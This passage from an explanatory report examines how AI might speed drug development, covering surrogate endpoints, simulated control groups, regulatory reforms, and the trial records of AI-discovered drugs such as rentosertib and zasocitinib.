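In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. The European Union has a similar route called conditional authorisation. Patients get good drugs years earlier this way, but they also take some that turn out not to help.

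Some surrogates have been badly misleading. Doctors used to give encainide and flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because such heartbeats predict sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Echt and colleagues (1991) found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72 percent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 percent. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 of those not taking it.

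The FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that, of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial after more than five years. Some of the other 26 may help patients in ways the trials missed, but doctors prescribed all of them in the meantime.

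A surrogate can mislead because it is a sign of the disease rather than a cause, or because the drug also does harm that the surrogate doesn't capture, as torcetrapib did by raising blood pressure. More data about the surrogate can't reveal that kind of harm. A surrogate that works for one type of drug may therefore fail for another, and it is least certain for the new kinds of treatment that Amodei expects from AI.

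AI could still help by finding a combination of scans and blood tests that predicts decline better than any single measurement. To check this surrogate, researchers need past trials that recorded both it and the final outcome, preferably for several types of drug. Bone density took 12 years to be accepted as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo attributes the delay less to the science than to scattered data, little money for work that benefits every company, and a slow, unclear regulatory process.

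Better surrogates would also change which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of blood cancers, where about 92 percent of FDA approvals relied on short-term surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. By the study's estimate, bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 percent.

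### Simulated control patients

Putting fewer patients on placebo can also save time. Reuters' *Big Pharma bets on AI to speed up clinical trials* (2023) reported that drugmakers were already using AI to shrink trials. One of the two methods is much safer than the other.

The more radical method replaces the control group with records of earlier patients, or with a model trained on them. This can halve the number of people a trial must recruit. But patients who join a trial today may be healthier or get better care than those in the records, which makes the drug look more effective than it is. In the 1980s and 1990s, comparisons with past patients suggested that very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a bone marrow transplant, helped women with advanced breast cancer live longer. Thousands of women had the treatment before randomised trials showed that it gave no clear survival benefit.

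The safer method keeps a randomised control group. A model predicts how each patient would do on placebo, using measurements from before treatment, and statisticians adjust the results for those predictions. This removes some of the variation between patients, and the number needed falls to

n × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between predicted and actual results. With a correlation of 0.5, the lung trial that needed 170 patients would need 128. If the predictions are useless, the trial loses almost nothing, because the comparison is still between randomised groups.

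In 2022, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted a version of this method developed by the company Unlearn. The method shortens recruitment, but patients still need as much follow-up as before.

### What regulators accept

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the US and European regulatory pipelines, partly because the rules are based on the assumption that most drugs don't work. He asks agencies to set standards now for simulated control groups, new surrogate endpoints, and AI predictions of doses and toxicity, so that companies can use these methods as soon as they are good enough. He told Patel that without reform, the pipeline "will get jammed up" with new drugs.

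The agencies have begun to do some of this. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on using AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company has to define the question it will use a model to answer, assess what would happen if the model were wrong, and show that the model is reliable enough for that use. The draft doesn't cover AI used only to help discover drugs or save office work, so companies can use AI for those purposes without convincing the FDA that it works. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development.

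Regulators have so far approved only modest AI tools for use in trials. In March 2025 the EMA accepted AIM-NASH, which helps pathologists judge liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease, and the FDA did the same that December. The tool makes readings more consistent, and a pathologist remains responsible for each one. Accepting it is a much smaller step than letting a model predict whether patients will live longer.

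The US and Europe are also moving away from animal tests. Congress removed the legal requirement for them in 2022. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan, starting with antibodies, to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. European law already requires researchers to use a recognised alternative if there is one. Replacing all the animal work on the lung drug would save at most 18 months, all of it before the first human dose.

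The FDA can also shorten its own review, and a programme it launched in 2025 aims to decide on selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to 12. Teslo also wants the US to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there begin treating patients about twice as fast. Copying Australia would help most with small early trials, which produce the human data that AI models lack.

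None of this has yet shortened the average drug's development time. The IQVIA Institute describes regulators as prominent in efforts to speed up development in 2025, but the median rose back to ten years that year. Drugs approved in 2025 had spent most of their time in trials under the older rules, so the median is weak evidence of how well the new rules work.

Requiring less human testing would be the largest change, and Narasimhan thinks regulators might do it if predictions became reliable enough. Researchers would first need a record of correct predictions. Suppose a company claims that at least 95 percent of the drugs its model picks will succeed. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the company would need 59 successes in a row, in full trials under the present rules. That is about three-quarters of the number of new medicines launched worldwide in 2025. If the trials began tomorrow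 and took seven years, regulators would have the evidence at the end of 2033, and only drugs that entered trials after that would benefit. Researchers could test narrower predictions, such as the right dose or the risk of liver damage, much sooner because early trials already measure both.

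## How drugs found with AI have done in human trials

Companies have been testing AI-discovered drugs in people since about 2015, so there are now some results to compare with the executives' view that AI helps but isn't enough on its own. Most of these results come from small, early trials.

### Which drugs count

Companies call a drug "AI-discovered" if software picked its target, designed its molecule, or found a new use for it. There is no agreed standard for the label, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

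Success rates depend on which drugs are counted as found with AI. A repurposed drug has already been through safety tests in people, so it will usually pass phase 1 again, but that isn't evidence that AI can design safe molecules. A new molecule for a validated target has better odds in phase 2, mostly because biologists had already found a good target. The hardest test of AI is a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI, and such drugs are still rare.

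### Success rates so far

The only broad count of results is from 2024. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The compounds included new molecules, vaccines, repurposed drugs and drugs for targets that AI had found. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds that 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023, mostly in phases 1 and 2.

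Reviews published in 2026 still rely on this count, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer data. The table compares this count with the Citeline figures for the whole industry.

| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 95% confidence interval | Industry, 2014–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (88%) | 68–97% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% | 28% |

The phase 2 result comes from too few drugs to mean much. If ten ordinary drugs each had a 28 percent chance of passing, four or more would pass about 30 percent of the time.

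Luck is a poor explanation for the phase 1 result, but how poor depends on the success rate assumed for ordinary drugs. If each has a 47 percent chance of moving on from phase 1, the chance that 24 of them would do this well is about 1 in 23,000. AIAIAI.FYI quotes the FDA's general guide to drug development, which puts the rate at about 70 percent. At that rate, the chance is about 1 in 24.

Even if it wasn't luck, the AI companies may have been testing easier drugs. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes use established biology and chemistry, which are less likely to cause safety problems. Small companies are also less likely than large ones to stop after phase 1. A start-up with only one drug will nearly always go on to phase 2 if it can raise the money, while a large company may drop a safe drug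 because it has a better one.

Many of the results also come from the companies themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns, and companies are keener to announce successes than failures. Three unannounced failures would cut the phase 2 success rate from 40 to 31 percent. Bringing the phase 1 rate down to the industry's 47 percent would take 21, so unannounced failures probably explain only part of that gap. But about half of the studies were in cancer, where drugs fail more often than average, so the comparison may slightly understate how well AI-discovered drugs do.

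*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, offers the simplest interpretation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at designing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has no clear advantage there yet. This is roughly what Leiden and Ricks would expect. The 2026 paper that Bender led reaches a similar conclusion and, according to Primack and Rychlewski, calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited".

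A real advantage in phase 1 would still be worth having. If 88 percent of candidates passed phase 1 and the success rates of later phases stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to about 12 percent. This assumes that the extra drugs reaching phase 2 are as likely to work as the others.

*Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* is less positive, and finds that AI-discovered drugs progress through trials at about the same rate as others. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as success. DSP-1181, which the AI company Exscientia and the drugmaker Sumitomo developed for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a good safety profile in phase 1 but was not developed further. It counts as a success if phase 1 is judged only on safety, but not if the drug also has to go on to phase 2.

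### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the most informative case, because AI supplied both the target and the molecule. The company's software analysed tissue data from patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, and picked out a protein called TNIK. It then generated and refined compounds to block TNIK. This work took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery: from algorithmic foundations to clinical translation*, which is a different paper from Bender's. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

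In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 21 sites in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and *Redefining drug discovery* reports that patients tolerated the drug well. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo.

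Any gain is encouraging in a disease that normally gets worse. But the trial had three dosing groups and a placebo group, each with only about 18 people. In 2025, Xu and colleagues reported confidence intervals of 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and −116 to 76 for placebo. A rough calculation from these puts the true difference between the two anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 millilitres, so the drug may work very well or not at all.

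The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had taken a dose. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which. The main endpoint is how fast forced vital capacity declines over the year, and a secondary endpoint is the time until a patient's disease clearly worsens.

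With 160 patients in each group, the trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, according to the formula used earlier for enrichment. If the standard deviation is about 300 millilitres, that is a difference of roughly 110 millilitres a year, similar to the effect of nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. So the trial is big enough to detect a useful drug but could easily miss a weak one. The FDA would probably also want results from patients outside China before approving the drug in the US.

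Insilico calls this the world's first phase 3 trial of a "generative AI-driven" drug. Whether it was first depends on what that phrase covers, because Generate Biomedicines began phase 3 trials of its asthma antibody GB-0895 eight months earlier, in January 2026. The company describes the antibody as "optimized using AI" to bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Its target, TSLP, was already validated, because doctors have prescribed another antibody against it since 2021. Generate plans to enrol 786 people in each of two trials and expects results in late 2028 or early 2029.

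### Zasocitinib

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is the closest to approval of any drug that people commonly call AI-designed. It blocks TYK2, a protein that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug, and Takeda bought it for $4 billion. BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* describes the phase 3 results as vindicating the deal.

AI didn't find zasocitinib's target, TYK2. A genome-wide association study linked TYK2 to psoriasis in 2010, according to *Therapeutic Potential of Targeting the JAK/STAT Pathway in Psoriasis*, and the FDA approved a rival TYK2 drug, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in 2022. Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and identified zasocitinib in 2020.

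*From Convenience to Clinical Efficacy* reports that in a 12-week phase 2b trial with 259 patients, every dose of zasocitinib beat placebo and higher doses worked better. Two phase 3 trials followed, one with 1,108 participants, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 percent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo.

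Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib (3 percent) than on an older pill called apremilast (1.5 percent) or placebo (under 1 percent), according to AJMC (2026). Psoriasis trials usually move placebo patients onto a real drug after a few months, so longer time on zasocitinib may explain some of the gap.

Takeda also tested zasocitinib directly against Sotyktu (deucravacitinib). Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, reports in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 percent on Sotyktu.

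This comparison counts against the view that chemistry hardly matters. Zasocitinib and Sotyktu act on the same target, but zasocitinib cleared the skin of 2.6 times as many patients. Stein Gold attributes the difference to zasocitinib being more selective and blocking the inflammatory signal for longer. *AI-Driven Chemistry*, a Dermatology Times interview about the drug's design, gives model-based estimates of daily TYK2 inhibition of 91 percent for zasocitinib and 24 percent for Sotyktu at its approved dose. Leiden is probably right that drugs rarely fail outright because of a bad molecule, but a better molecule can help many more people.

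It is harder to say how much AI contributed. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-Designed Pill Bests BMS' Sotyktu in Head-to-Head Psoriasis Trial* uses the label "AI-designed" without questioning it, but Nimbus's research president, Peter Tummino, declined in an interview with PharmaVoice to call a molecule from 2020 the "first AI-approved drug". The chemists also relied heavily on physics simulations, and nobody knows what they would have found without the machine learning.

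The FDA is reviewing Takeda's application, which includes results from nearly 3,000 patients. It is due to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

### Recursion and other setbacks

Recursion, a US company, photographs huge numbers of cells and uses AI to spot compounds that make diseased cells look healthy again. It used this method to identify an old compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain.

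Recursion tested REC-994 against placebo in 62 patients for a year. The drug was safe, and the clusters appeared to shrink on brain scans at the higher dose, but longer follow-up didn't confirm the shrinkage. *AI in Drug Discovery* links the weak results with a restructuring of the company's pipeline. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, along with drugs for an inherited tumour disease and a bowel infection.

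The company inherited other setbacks when it merged with Exscientia in 2024. Exscientia had worked on DSP-1181, and had stopped a cancer programme targeting a protein called the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs had little effect.

Recursion had a more hopeful result in 2025 with REC-4881, which it licensed from Takeda. It tested the drug in familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps. After 13 weeks, the median patient's polyp burden had fallen by 43 percent. But only about a dozen patients had results, and there was no placebo group. As with REC-994, Recursion had used AI to find a new use for an existing compound.

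BenevolentAI's eczema ointment, BEN-2293, failed more clearly. The company had used AI to choose its targets, a family of receptors involved in both itching and inflammation. In a phase 2a trial with 91 patients, reported in 2023, the ointment was safe but reduced neither itching nor inflammation more than placebo did. BenevolentAI later cut 30 percent of its workforce. Verge Genomics had a similar disappointment with a drug for the nerve disease ALS. AI had identified it, but it didn't get past an early trial, as Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

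REC-994 and BEN-2293 were both safe but not effective enough. Their failures suggest that a target chosen by AI needs as much testing as any other. Many conventional drugs fail in the same way, so these failures aren't a sign that AI is worse than people at choosing targets.

### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs has the most admired design software but no results in people. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, described its drugs as still preclinical on 5 November. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the $5 billion in funding on 17 November, it reported positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases. Hassabis said the money would help drive the first programmes "towards clinical trials", which implies that no trials had begun. In January 2025 he had hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year.

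Investors have now put $7.7 billion into Isomorphic in three rounds, according to *50亿美元！AI制药最大单笔融资诞生* (王, 2026). Drug companies have been more cautious. In 2024 Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million upfront and Novartis paid $37.5 million. Together they promised up to $2.9 billion more if the joint projects reach agreed goals, so the upfront money is less than 3 percent of the possible total.

Even if Isomorphic gave its first drug to a volunteer in early 2027, it would need faster trials than usual to meet Hassabis's ten-year deadline.

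### Whether the FDA has approved an AI drug

In early November 2026, 金融界 reported that no drug designed entirely by AI had US approval. AIAIAI.FYI, which last checked its list on 18 November, found that no AI-discovered drug had "full FDA approval". The first statement covers only drugs designed entirely by AI, and the second covers only full approvals.

A strict reading of "entirely" or "fully" makes the first statement almost impossible to disprove, because people have contributed to every AI-designed drug so far. Even FDA approval of rentosertib wouldn't disprove it.

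If finding a new use for an existing drug counts, the first approval of a drug found with AI came in May 2022, when the FDA approved baricitinib, Eli Lilly's arthritis pill, for COVID-19. In February 2020, Richardson and colleagues, who included researchers at BenevolentAI, had used the company's software to look for existing drugs that might help against the disease, and proposed baricitinib. In a later trial of 1,525 hospital patients, 8 percent of those on baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 13 percent on placebo, although the trial missed its main endpoint, a combined measure of worsening.

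| What AI has to have done | US approval |
|---|---|
| Found a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib for COVID-19, in 2022 |
| Helped chemists design a molecule for a known target | None widely accepted as such; zasocitinib decision due in March 2027 |
| Found the target and designed the molecule | None; rentosertib is in phase 3 |
| Done everything without people | None, and no such drug is in trials |

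If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, some journalists will probably call it the first AI drug and others will dispute that. The approval would be good news for people with psoriasis but weak evidence that AI can find new targets, because the drug's target was already known.

### Speed, success rates and cures

Rentosertib is good evidence that AI can speed up the start of the process, which took eighteen months instead of four to five years. But the first human trial began in 2021, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main phase 3 results. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. Human testing would then take eight or nine years, a little less than the median of ten. That includes the fifteen months between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first dose in phase 3.

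Zasocitinib has moved faster, with an FDA decision due about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound. This is partly because it was tested on psoriasis, where researchers can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

The evidence on success rates should improve, but slowly. If AI raises the phase 2 success rate from 28 to 40 percent, researchers would need results from about 160 drugs to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The 2024 count had ten. If AI doubled the rate to 56 percent, about 30 drugs would be enough. A very large improvement should therefore be detectable within a few years, but a modest one might not be until the 2030s. Researchers would also have to compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional ones for similar diseases and targets, because the AI-discovered drugs could succeed more often just by addressing easier ones.

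There is much less evidence about cures. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial measures whether the drug slows the loss of lung capacity, and GB-0895 is meant to control asthma with two injections a year. Zasocitinib completely clears the skin of about a third of patients, who would probably have to keep taking it. All three would be useful, and most medicines don't cure anything either, but Amodei and Hassabis were forecasting cures.

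The nearest thing to a cure may be a treatment tailored to each patient with the help of AI. Primack and Rychlewski call a phase 3 trial by Merck and Moderna perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI. For each person with melanoma, software chooses which mutations in the tumour the immune system should attack. Moderna then makes a treatment aimed at those mutations, which the patient takes with Merck's existing drug Keytruda after surgery. The companies have announced that the combination met its goals for delaying the cancer's return and its spread to distant parts of the body. Some of these patients may never have melanoma again, but it will take years of follow-up to find out how many.
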